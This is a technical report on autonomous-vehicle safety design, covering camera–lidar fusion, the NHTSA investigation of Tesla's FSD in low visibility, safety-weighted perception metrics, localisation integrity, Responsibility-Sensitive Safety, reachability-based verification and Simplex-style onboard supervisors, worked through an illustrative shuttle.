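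In late fusion, each detector produces its own list of objects and software merges the lists. Engineers can see when the detectors disagree, but each detector may already have discarded weak evidence that would have been convincing when combined with evidence from the others. The merging rule can also discard a correct detection. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a voter that excludes any perception model whose output deviates strongly from the others. If two of three models relied on cameras and low sun blinded both, such a voter could exclude the lidar model that had detected a pedestrian.

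Fusing camera and lidar data also adds delay. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) compared a lidar-only model with a camera-lidar model on the same graphics card. The fused model had the higher average precision, 68.4 against 64.3, but took 119 ms instead of 80 ms. When the researchers scored each detection against where the object had moved by the time the computation finished, the fused model dropped to 49.2 and the lidar-only model to 53.6. Faster inference software cut the times to 20 ms for the fused model and 9 ms for the lidar-only model, and put the fused model ahead again. Because the delay depends on the software and hardware, a manufacturer has to measure it on the computer that goes into the vehicle.

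### The argument over camera-only sensing

Tesla relies on cameras alone. It removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek (2026). According to a machine-written summary, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that conflicting readings from several sensors confuse the system and create more risk than using a single type of sensor. The RAF results partly support this, since a degraded sensor can make fusion worse, but they also show a partial remedy that keeps the sensor.

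Waymo (2026), by contrast, wrote after more than 200 million miles that safe driverless operation at scale requires more than cameras. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov argues that camera-only systems stop improving before they are reliable enough for a driverless car, and that lidar's price is a poor objection because each hardware generation has been much cheaper than the last. Waymo also expects its sixth-generation sensor set, which combines cameras, lidar and radar, to cope with extreme winter weather. The company's mileage is strong evidence that this combination can work, but weaker evidence that cameras alone cannot, because Waymo did not drive those miles with cameras alone.

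Tesla's driverless record is still short. By mid-2026, a year into the service, its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision, about as many as Waymo drives in a day, according to Electrek. The service has since grown, and Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that it covered more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in the autumn, although Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally. Price (2026), in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*, reports that Musk has also used that phrase for Waymo's cars and promoted a Tesla update for detecting animals at night. Collisions with animals are weak evidence about sensor choice unless investigators establish whether the car failed to detect the animal or detected it but failed to avoid it.

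The most detailed public evidence against relying on cameras alone comes from a US defect investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not recognise that its cameras were impaired or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update to its visibility check might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare.

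The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for its detection distances in fog, smoke and glare, and for material behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect and report its own poor visibility. The agency has not concluded that the lack of radar caused the crashes. A count of nine crashes also provides neither a crash rate nor a comparison with similar cars that have radar.

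For the shuttle, the evidence favours using several kinds of sensor. Nobody on board can take over when low sun blinds the cameras, and a limit of a few failures in 10 million would be hard to meet if a single cause could disable all of perception. A manufacturer could still justify using only cameras, but it would need data on how they perform in glare and fog, or an ODD that excludes these conditions and a reliable way to detect them.

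### Why average accuracy is a poor measure of safety

Researchers usually rank detectors by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off over all thresholds, and mAP is its mean over object types.

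A vehicle runs its detector at one confidence threshold, and mAP does not show how well the detector performs there. mAP also gives every object of a type equal weight, so missing a car parked 50 m away in the next lane lowers the score as much as missing one 10 m directly ahead. It also ignores the direction of an error. Tanaka and colleagues shifted every object within 20 m by 0.6 m in otherwise perfect data and fed the result to a planner in simulation. The mAP was about 83 whether the objects were moved closer or farther away. The driving score was 0.928 with perfect data and 0.935 when objects appeared too close. It fell to 0.858 when they appeared too far away, because the planner left too little room.

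Safety-weighted measures are meant to correct this. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines detection quality, the object's relevance to a possible collision, and detection time into a single score. Other measures use time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. For the shuttle and a person standing 30 m ahead, it is 2.2 s. *EPSM* (2025) combines time to collision with the likely severity of the collision, so that missing a pedestrian can count for more than missing a car.

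The most direct approach is to let a planner drive using the detections. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) did this with detectors before and after adapting them to a new vehicle. One planner succeeded in more driving events with the adapted detectors, mainly because it had fewer collisions. With perfect object data, that planner succeeded in 89.7% of events and another in only 56.8%, so a poor result can come from the planner instead of perception. Other road users in these tests followed recorded paths and could not react to the vehicle.

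Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure errors without a planner, by the braking they would demand. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking needed at any moment while the detector misses it. With a stationary object, this is the stopping-distance formula solved for a:

a = v² ÷ (2 × (R − v × t))

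R is the distance to the object. If the shuttle detects a person at 30 m, it has to brake at 4.2 m/s². If it detects them half a second later, it needs 6.0 m/s², and after another quarter of a second it needs 7.6 m/s², which is more than a dry road allows. For a phantom, a reported object that does not exist, the researchers add up the speed the vehicle would lose while the phantom lasts. One phantom car that lasted 19 s never required more than gentle braking, but the vehicle would have lost a total of 7.2 m/s (26 km/h).

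The researchers ran three detection pipelines on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, with a reaction time of 0.3 s. They scored only objects that could have reached the car within five seconds. A miss counted as critical if it demanded at least 4 m/s², and a phantom if it cost at least 2.5 m/s. These are the results for cars in nuScenes, where each object counts once however long the error lasts:

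| Pipeline | Sensors | Missed cars | Critical misses | Phantom cars | Critical phantoms | Total speed lost to phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | Lidar | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and camera | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 | 4,723 m/s |

CenterPoint produced more phantom detections than AB3DMOT, but they would have slowed the car by a third less because they did not last as long. BEVFusion cut phantom detections by about nine tenths but missed the most cars. All three pipelines used the same confidence threshold even though each detector assigns scores differently, so this result does not prove that fusion causes misses. The trade-off between phantom detections and missed cars still matters for a shuttle with standing passengers, and a single accuracy score would hide it.

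The counts of critical misses are upper bounds because the filter ignored lanes, and roughly 90% of the critical missed cars were off the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. A stricter filter that followed one predicted path per vehicle reduced the critical misses for cars and trucks across all three pipelines from 2,946 to 47, but it could overlook collisions that begin with a sudden manoeuvre. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures to find errors worth investigating, not to certify a vehicle.

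### Localisation integrity

A localisation system can be accurate on average and still occasionally put the vehicle in the wrong lane. The vehicle cannot observe its true position error while driving, so it needs a trustworthy bound on that error. Aviation developed the method of calculating such a bound for satellite navigation, according to the survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026).

The alert limit is the largest position error that the driving task can tolerate. The localisation software continuously calculates a protection level, which is a bound that the true error should exceed only with a very small, stated probability. If the protection level reaches the alert limit, the system raises an alarm.

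The shuttle is 2.0 m wide and drives in a 3.5 m lane, so when it is centred it has (3.5 − 2.0) ÷ 2 = 0.75 m on each side. Some of this margin must allow for control error, because the shuttle never follows the planned path exactly. If control error can reach 0.25 m, the sideways alert limit is 0.50 m. Map errors and a slightly crooked heading would reduce it further.

With a protection level of 0.30 m, the shuttle can keep driving. At 0.60 m it must raise the alarm, even if the true error is only 0.10 m. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) treats this case as a valid bound but an unavailable service, meaning that the system still outputs a position but the vehicle must not rely on it for this task. Frequent alarms make the shuttle unreliable as transport, but they do not make it dangerous.

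A true error of 0.60 m with a protection level of 0.30 m is dangerous because the shuttle could leave its lane without any alarm. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) calls this hazardous misleading information. It defines integrity risk as the probability that, during a given operation, the error exceeds the alert limit and no effective warning follows within a permitted time. That time has to be short because an estimate drifting sideways at 0.3 m/s uses up more than half of the shuttle's 0.50 m in one second.

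Typical errors must be far smaller than the alert limit. If the sideways error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, an integrity risk of 1 in 10 million requires a protection level of 5.3 standard deviations, or 0.53 m. With an alert limit below 0.53 m, the alarm would sound all the time. Real errors can be larger than a normal distribution predicts, for example when buildings reflect satellite signals or when road works have changed the landmarks in the map. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), on positioning in tunnels, warns against calling a calculated bound a protection level until tests have shown how often the true error exceeds it.

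Position errors along the road need their own limit. If the shuttle is 2 m ahead of its estimated position, it will stop 2 m past the stop line and start slowing for the hidden crossing 2 m late.

### Unfamiliar objects and misplaced confidence

A learned detector recognises a fixed set of object types. It may misclassify an object outside that set, such as a fallen tree or a person carrying a mattress, or treat it as background and report nothing.

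Perception can also detect occupied space without identifying what occupies it. Aslam and colleagues use a second lidar processing path that groups nearby points and applies fixed geometric rules, with no learned model. This path can detect obstacles that never appeared in training images. However, its fixed size limits may exclude unusually small objects, and fog or spray can produce clusters of points that look solid. An onboard supervisor can watch for unfamiliar objects and switch to this path while the vehicle is driving.

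Most detectors attach a confidence score to each object, which people easily read as a probability. If a detector is calibrated, about 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9 are real. A detector calibrated in clear weather may not stay calibrated in fog, where it can be wrong with high confidence. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) set the confidence threshold of an existing camera detector to miss at most 20% of objects. With one threshold for all weather, the detector exceeded that limit in fog. Separate thresholds for each type of weather kept it within the limit, but produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image depending on the conditions, too many for a shuttle to brake for every one.

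A 20% limit is also far too high for the shuttle, whose perception and localisation together may fail in at most 1.5 of every 10 million hidden-pedestrian situations. To guarantee that rate, the statistical method behind these thresholds would need at least 6.7 million independent examples from the same conditions, even if the detector missed nobody in any of them. Confidence scores also apply only to objects that the detector has reported, so a pedestrian it overlooks completely has no score to lower.

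## Designing planning and motion control

Perception and localisation describe the road as it is now. Because a plan covers the next few seconds, its safety also depends on what other people do in that time and on how closely the vehicle can follow the plan on the road surface it meets.

### From route to brake pressure

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes the usual pipeline. Route planning finds a way across the map from start to destination. Behaviour planning chooses manoeuvres such as following, yielding or changing lane, and trajectory planning computes the short-term motion that carries them out. A tracking controller below these layers keeps the vehicle as close to the trajectory as possible, as *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains.

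Each planning layer produces more precise output than the one before. In Autoware, an open-source driving stack, the route is a list of lane numbers. The behaviour layer produces a path with approximate positions, a maximum speed and the area in which the vehicle may drive. The motion layer adjusts that path within those limits to produce the final trajectory.

The lower layers also have to run faster. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, mention replanning rates of 20 times a second and higher. For the illustrative shuttle at 50 km/h, plausible rates would be:

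| Layer | Output | Updates | Distance driven between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Sequence of lanes | At departure and after a closure | Varies |
| Behaviour | "Follow the van", "yield at the crossing" | 10 per second | 1.4 m |
| Trajectory | Positions and speeds for the next 5 s | 20 per second | 0.7 m |
| Tracking controller | Steering angle, motor torque, brake pressure | 100 per second | 0.14 m |

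A fast controller cannot make up for a slow planner, because it will follow an outdated trajectory just as precisely as a current one.

Prediction software connects perception to planning. In an early release of Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, prediction ran each time perception published a new list of obstacles, and it estimated a future path for each one. The behaviour layer needs these paths to decide whether to yield, and the trajectory layer needs them to keep clear of the obstacles.

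Planners usually use the most likely motion of each road user, which makes driving smooth. A person standing at the kerb, for example, will probably wait. A safety check must also cover the possibility that they step out, but if the shuttle braked for everything a pedestrian could physically do, it could never pass anyone on a pavement. Designers therefore need a rule for which behaviours a plan must allow for.

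### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed such a rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. RSS is based on the legal duty of care, under which drivers must take reasonable care but need not prepare for everything others could conceivably do. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to keep the vehicle from causing collisions, a weaker goal than avoiding all collisions.

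The model formalises five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, it must not insist on its right of way, it must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. The first rule gives a minimum distance between a vehicle and the one it follows in the same lane:

d = v₁ × t + a × t² ÷ 2 + (v₁ + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b₁) − v₂² ÷ (2 × b₂)

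Here v₁ is the follower's speed, v₂ the leader's speed and t the follower's response time. The follower may accelerate at up to a during the response time and then brakes at b₁ or harder. The leader brakes at b₂ at most.

The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes, pessimistically assuming it is accelerating when the leader starts to brake. The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the leader's braking distance, which reduces the gap needed because the leader keeps moving forward while braking. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

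If the shuttle follows a van and both travel at 13.9 m/s, with an acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s², maximum braking of 8 m/s² and a response time of 0.5 s, the distance is 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.8 − 12.1 = 22.9 m, or about 23 m, which matches the shuttle's emergency stopping distance only by coincidence. With a response time of 1.0 s, it is 13.9 + 1.0 + 31.6 − 12.1 = 34.4 m. The extra half second adds 11.5 m. The shuttle would cover only 7 m in that time at constant speed, but it may also speed up and then need more distance to brake.

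When the gap falls below d, the follower must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. It may accelerate by no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still unsafe, it must not start. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The follower starts with a safe gap. If the gap later becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough at that moment for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends with a safe gap or a standstill, and the same argument then applies again.

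RSS applies to each pair of vehicles separately, so the shuttle can calculate a limit for every neighbour and obey the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, formalises RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and gives a machine-checked proof that the model is safe and optimal along the direction of travel.

### Assumed braking and foreseeable behaviour

The proof holds only for the numbers that go into it. Changing one assumption at a time in the shuttle's example gives these distances:

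| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Original values, with a 0.5 s response | 23 m |
| Response takes 1.0 s | 34 m |
| Shuttle can brake at only 3 m/s² | 32 m |
| Van can brake at 10 m/s² | 25 m |
| Van can stop instantly | 35 m |

If the shuttle follows at 23 m and the van brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the shuttle hits it at about 16 km/h in the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on the assumed values, and they want regulators to set reasonable ones. A higher value for the leader's braking covers more real cars but makes the follower drive more defensively. With an infinite value, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as stationary.

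In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated that the minimum following distance under RSS for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how hard each can brake. The longest distance applies when the follower is on ice and the leader has excellent grip. This can happen on a single stretch of road if the leader's tyres run in a cleared track and the follower's run slightly to one side of it. Intel supported the research while it was working with Mobileye on RSS.

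Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses. Suppose the shuttle can always brake at 6 m/s² and follows a loaded lorry that cannot brake harder than 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a minimum distance of 1.5 m. But the shuttle gains 3.0 m on the lorry before its speed drops to the lorry's, so it would hit the lorry during the stop, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the lorry's. The original proof assumes that the leader brakes harder than the follower, so they added a second calculation for cases where the leader does not.

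One way to handle varying conditions is to split the operational design domain (ODD) into small regions, such as dry flat road or icy hill, and prove a safe distance for the worst case in each. The vehicle must then determine which region it is in, and it may get this wrong. *SafeCast*, a motion-forecasting model from 2025, instead estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recorded movements of surrounding road users. This may work for a lorry that pulls away slowly, but a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes can still brake hard if a child runs into the road. According to calibration studies cited in *VLM-CASE* (2026), values that match average human driving may be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones.

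Standard 2846 from the engineering society IEEE lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must take into account in a set of scenarios. In an overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) contrasts the theoretical worst case, in which a car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, with what drivers consider reasonably foreseeable from experience. A companion document from April 2025, IEEE 3321, explains how to find values or ranges for the assumptions, and an amendment in May 2026 added scenarios and road users, according to IEEE (2026). The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE's working group states that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

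All eight voting members of that group are companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, while regulators attend occasionally as observers. Developers therefore largely choose the numbers themselves, and UN Regulation No. 185 does not set them either. The shuttle's manufacturer should thus list its response time and both braking values among the assumptions in its safety case.

### Plans that end in a safe stop

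Another method uses reachable sets to check each planned trajectory against everything that other road users might do. A road user's reachable set contains all the positions and speeds they could have at a particular moment, given their present state and the limits on their movement. A pedestrian who can walk at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 2 m after one second and within 4 m after two. Traffic rules make the set smaller, for example by excluding the wrong side of the road for an oncoming car.

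Pek and Althoff use these sets in a cycle that repeats as the vehicle drives:

1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory based on the most likely motion of other road users.
2. Verification software computes the areas that others could legally occupy at each moment.
3. It finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which the vehicle can still brake or swerve clear of those areas.
4. From that point, it computes a fail-safe trajectory to a state in which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a permitted place.
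5. The vehicle may follow the intended trajectory up to that point. If the next cycle produces no new verified plan, it carries out the fail-safe trajectory it already has.

Every accepted plan thus ends in a verified safe stop, and the safety proof again uses induction. The vehicle begins at a standstill, and in every later cycle it has either a new verified plan or the rest of the old one. On a motorway, where stopping is itself dangerous, the plan can end differently, for example by switching to an adaptive cruise controller that engineers have proved correct (*SanDRA*, 2025).

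The proof establishes legal safety, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines as the vehicle never causing an accident as long as others follow traffic rules. The proof assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view, and that people and vehicles move no faster than the model allows. Pek and Althoff limited pedestrians to 2 m/s in their experiments, which is slower than a running child. Their prediction can adjust to a road user who breaks the rules, but the guarantee does not cover every collision that person might cause. The shuttle's limit of 2.5 failures in 10 million situations applies to collisions regardless of fault, so legal safety alone would not meet it.

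Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one experiment, they replaced the planner with a deliberately bad one that picked random speeds and made the car weave, but the car still stopped in front of a foam vehicle. In another, the car swerved around a foam pedestrian and then stopped. Verification took between 13 and 26 ms in the three scenarios they describe in detail.

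The researchers also tested how often the method would intervene in ordinary traffic. A person drove a 17 km route near Munich four times, and they later ran the verification on the recordings. In the drive with the most interventions, it failed to verify 101 of 6,157 plans, or 1.64%. Of these, 47 were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely or the position of other road users was too uncertain. The other 54 were false alarms, of which 33 came from right-of-way rules missing from the software, 14 from the numerical solver, and 7 from a car that had left the mapped area.

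If a calculation fails, the vehicle remains safe because it still has its previous fail-safe trajectory, but the ride can become unpleasant. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%. A seated passenger might hardly notice this, but a standing shuttle passenger would.

### The hidden crossing

Reachable sets can also represent people that the sensors cannot detect. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies the method to hidden areas. It uses braking of 4 m/s² as a compromise, because gentler braking is more comfortable but makes the vehicle more likely to need a fail-safe manoeuvre.

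For the shuttle, the software would have to assume that someone may emerge from behind the parked vans at any moment. Suppose there are 2 m between the vans and the shuttle's path. At 2 m/s, a pedestrian crosses that gap in T = 1 s. If the shuttle is closer than v × T when they appear, its front passes before they reach its path. If it is further away, it must be able to stop, so even at exactly v × T it needs:

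v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a) ≤ v × T, which gives v ≤ 2 × a × (T − t)

With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the highest safe speed is 6 m/s, or 22 km/h. On a wet road, where braking drops to 4 m/s², it is 14 km/h. If a child runs out at 4 m/s, the time available, T, is only 0.5 s. The shuttle needs all of that time to react, so no speed above zero would be safe.

Koopman and colleagues warn that treating every parked car as if it hid such a child would cause permanent gridlock. They suggest that vehicles drive less cautiously in the middle of the night, more cautiously when children are nearby, and very slowly when a ball rolls into the road. This is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about probability instead of a guarantee. The shuttle's designers can prove that, at 22 km/h, it copes with a walking pedestrian. For running children, they still need the risk budget and data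 on how often children run out at that crossing.

### Margins for the real vehicle

A proof about a trajectory applies to the vehicle only if the vehicle follows that trajectory closely enough. Pek and Althoff suggest allowing for tracking error either by having the planner treat every obstacle as larger than it is, or by verifying all the positions the vehicle might reach around its planned path. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, took the second approach, accounting for sensor noise and disturbances, and tested it on an automated vehicle.

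The shuttle's sideways control error can reach 0.25 m, so its planner should treat each parked van as at least 0.25 m wider. The planner should also allow for errors along the direction of travel. On a wet road, with braking of 4 m/s², the shuttle needs 31 m to stop. Travelling 0.3 m/s faster than planned adds 1.2 m, and a 5% downhill slope reduces braking to about 3.5 m/s², which adds another 3.5 m. With 0.5 m for position error, the total is about 36 m, which a sensing range of 40 m would still cover.

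The total delay has to fit within the 0.5 s reaction time. If detection takes 0.2 s, the result may wait up to 0.05 s for the next planning cycle, and verification may take another 0.04 s. This leaves 0.21 s for the controller to act and the brakes to build up pressure. If this takes 0.3 s, the reaction time is 0.59 s, and every distance in the safety argument based on 0.5 s is too short.

Friction limits steering and braking together, because the tyres have to supply both forces. If the road can support a total acceleration of g and the vehicle turns with a sideways acceleration of s, the braking that remains is:

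b = √(g² − s²)

If the shuttle turns at the signalised junction at 6 m/s on a curve with a 15 m radius, its sideways acceleration is 6² ÷ 15 = 2.4 m/s². On a wet road that can support 4 m/s², this leaves 3.2 m/s² for braking. A planner that still uses 4 m/s² for braking would underestimate the stopping distance in the turn.

Grip is hard to measure before the vehicle needs it. Koopman and colleagues list puddles, worn brakes, cold tyres and loose debris among the things that can reduce it, and suggest that vehicles occasionally test their own brakes. The planner should also leave the controller some grip in reserve. A planned stop at 4 m/s² leaves plenty on a dry road, but on the wet road it uses all the available grip, so the controller could not brake harder to correct an error. In platoons, where vehicles use radio messages to follow one another more closely, the same errors take up a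 larger share of the gap.

### Modular stacks, end-to-end models and language models

Developers increasingly replace hand-written planning rules with learned models, and they can do this in stages. Autoware's *autonomous driving stack architecture* first replaces only the planner. Perception still describes the surroundings, and a learned model turns that description into a trajectory. Such a model can learn from human driving data how to merge, give way and edge past obstacles, so engineers do not have to write rules for every such situation.

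An end-to-end model also replaces the object list between perception and planning, which can preserve information the list leaves out, such as whether a pedestrian is looking down at a phone. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and text into driving actions, sometimes with a written explanation. Its training on language and images may help it interpret a handwritten diversion sign or a police officer's gestures.

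| Design | Main gain | Inspecting a decision | Reproducing it | Constraining it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, with written rules | Clear responsibilities and separate tests | Engineers can trace it to an object and a rule | Straightforward if they log inputs and timing | They can change a rule |
| Modular, with a learned planner | Better negotiation with other drivers | They can read the planner's inputs but not its reasons | They also need the exact model version | They can check the trajectory against the object list |
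| End-to-end | Keeps details that an object list loses | There may be no object list to read | They need the full sensor data | A check needs separate perception |
| Vision-language-action | May interpret unusual scenes and instructions | The written explanation may not match the real cause | Wording and random sampling can change the result | Engineers must translate text into exact limits |

Random sampling can affect other learned planners too. A diffusion model, for example, refines random noise into a trajectory, so the same scene can produce different plans unless engineers also record the starting noise. Having several plans can be useful when the vehicle could reasonably either keep its lane or change it. Autoware's *detailed architectural interface* describes a design in which generators propose trajectories and a selector chooses among them. A checker can reject an unsafe proposal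 and leave others for the selector. The Diffusion Planner in Autoware 2.0.0 produces only one candidate by default, so rejecting it would leave the vehicle dependent on a fallback.

Engineers can constrain a learned planner without understanding how it reaches its decisions. Pek and Althoff's verification can check trajectories from any planner, as their test with the random planner showed. SanDRA applies the same idea to a large language model that chooses driving actions. SanDRA computes which motions would carry out the chosen action within the traffic rules, removes those that violate the safe distance, and prepares a fail-safe plan in parallel. Similarly, the Simplex design pairs a complex controller with a simple, verifiable backup, as Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synergistic Simplex*.

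This protection is harder to provide for end-to-end driving. The verification software needs a list of obstacles and a map of the lanes, and the end-to-end model may provide neither. The manufacturer would then have to build a second perception system for the verification software and keep the map up to date. If the second system misses a pedestrian, the verification software can approve a trajectory that hits them.

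For the shuttle, a learned planner within a modular stack is the easiest design to defend. A map of the shuttle's fixed route is cheap to maintain, and the manufacturer can test planning against the share of the risk budget allotted to it, 0.6 failures in 10 million situations. A company that wants to enter dozens of cities has a stronger reason to choose an end-to-end model.

### Japan's proposal for end-to-end systems

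In an October 2026 paper, Japan warned the UN working group that end-to-end decisions are hard to understand and reproduce. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the paper, Japan also recognised that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy, because they depend less on high-definition maps.

Japan proposes that governments settle whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements before drafting any amendments. The group received the paper for its meeting in Sydney on 6–9 October, and its work plan for the next phase of the rules runs to 2028. Until governments agree on amendments, end-to-end systems would fall under the same general requirements in No. 185 as any other ADS.

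This order makes sense because "end-to-end" would be hard to define in a rule. A developer could add an object list to a single learned model just for display and call the system modular. Governments could instead write requirements for each concern and apply them to every design. To make decisions reproducible, for instance, they could require manufacturers to store the sensor data, the model version and any random starting values from before a collision. Investigators could then replay the decision and test whether the vehicle would have braked if the pedestrian had worn a lighter coat.

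## Building the onboard supervisor and the fallback

Checks on a planned trajectory help only if they still work when the driving stack fails. The onboard supervisor therefore needs its own information about the road and its own connection to the brakes. If the supervisor overrules the stack, a fallback has to bring the vehicle to a stop. Engineers try to keep the supervisor and the fallback simple enough to verify, and to make sure they do not fail for the same reasons as the stack.

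### The Simplex principle

Many designs for onboard supervisors follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). It runs a capable but complex program that engineers cannot fully verify, alongside a simple one that they can. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system has the safety of the simple program and the features of the complex one.

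Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea by pairing a fast sorting program that may contain errors with bubble sort, which is slow but can be proved correct. A small verified routine lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the items instead, so the output is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

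Steering and braking commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the vehicle executes the command. It rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and accepts the rest. The supervisor will let the illustrative shuttle's stack brake late or take a corner clumsily as long as an emergency stop would still work.

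For a person standing in the shuttle's path, that limit is the stopping distance of 23 m. If the supervisor checks 20 times a second, the shuttle covers 0.7 m between checks. The supervisor therefore has to act at 23.7 m if the stack has not begun to brake. Acting at 40 m would leave more room for error, but the supervisor would often interrupt a stack that was about to brake smoothly.

The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while the secondary one uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

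According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they assume can occur. The shuttle's supervisor therefore needs its own processor, memory and power supply. An aircraft's instruments measure most of what its controller needs to know, but the shuttle's supervisor also needs a way to detect people in the road.

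### Voting, checking and second channels

Simplex is one of several ways to arrange redundant parts:

| Design | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Three or more units do the same job, and the vehicle follows the majority | Outvotes a unit with a random hardware fault | Units with the same gap in their training can outvote the one that is right |
| Doer/checker pair | One unit plans, and another accepts or rejects the plan | The checker can be much simpler than the planner | A rejection leaves the vehicle without a plan |
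| Simplex | A simple controller takes over when a check fails | A verified safe action is always ready | The safe action may be a hard stop in traffic |
| Full second channel | A separate set of sensors, computers and software can drive the vehicle | It can continue to a safe place | It costs more and may be as hard to verify as the first |

Voting works better for measurements than for plans. Three wheel-speed sensors should give nearly the same value, so an outlier is probably faulty. But planners may produce different paths without any of them being wrong. For example, the shuttle could safely pass a fallen branch on either side, but averaging the two paths would steer it into the branch.

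Designers often combine these methods. The Boeing 777 has two flight controllers as well as triple redundancy at two levels of its hardware. NVIDIA describes a driver-assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which an end-to-end model does the core driving while a parallel "classical" safety stack adds redundancy and limits. When NVIDIA announced Halos, the safety system behind that stack, Marco Pavone, its lead researcher on automated vehicles, said that end-to-end development rules out the traditional method of designing and verifying a system part by part. Engineers can still use that method to verify a separate safety stack.

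### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex applies the principle to obstacle detection. Its supervisor checks the learned model using lidar and fixed geometric rules, and brakes to a full stop if the model has missed a dangerous obstacle. Bansal and colleagues developed Synergistic Simplex to make this arrangement less disruptive.

Both versions depend on a detectability bound. The geometric detector is certain to detect an obstacle if

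y ≥ k × x + b

where y is the obstacle's height and x its distance, while k and b depend on the lidar and the detection software. Lidar beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller for enough of them to hit it.

Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 m for the shuttle. At its stopping distance of 23 m, the guarantee covers obstacles at least 0.56 m high, which includes a standing toddler. A person lying on the road might be only 0.3 m high, and the guarantee would cover them only within 10 m. The shuttle could drive no faster than 30 km/h if it had to stop in that distance. The smallest obstacle the manufacturer wants to cover therefore sets the highest speed at which the guarantee holds.

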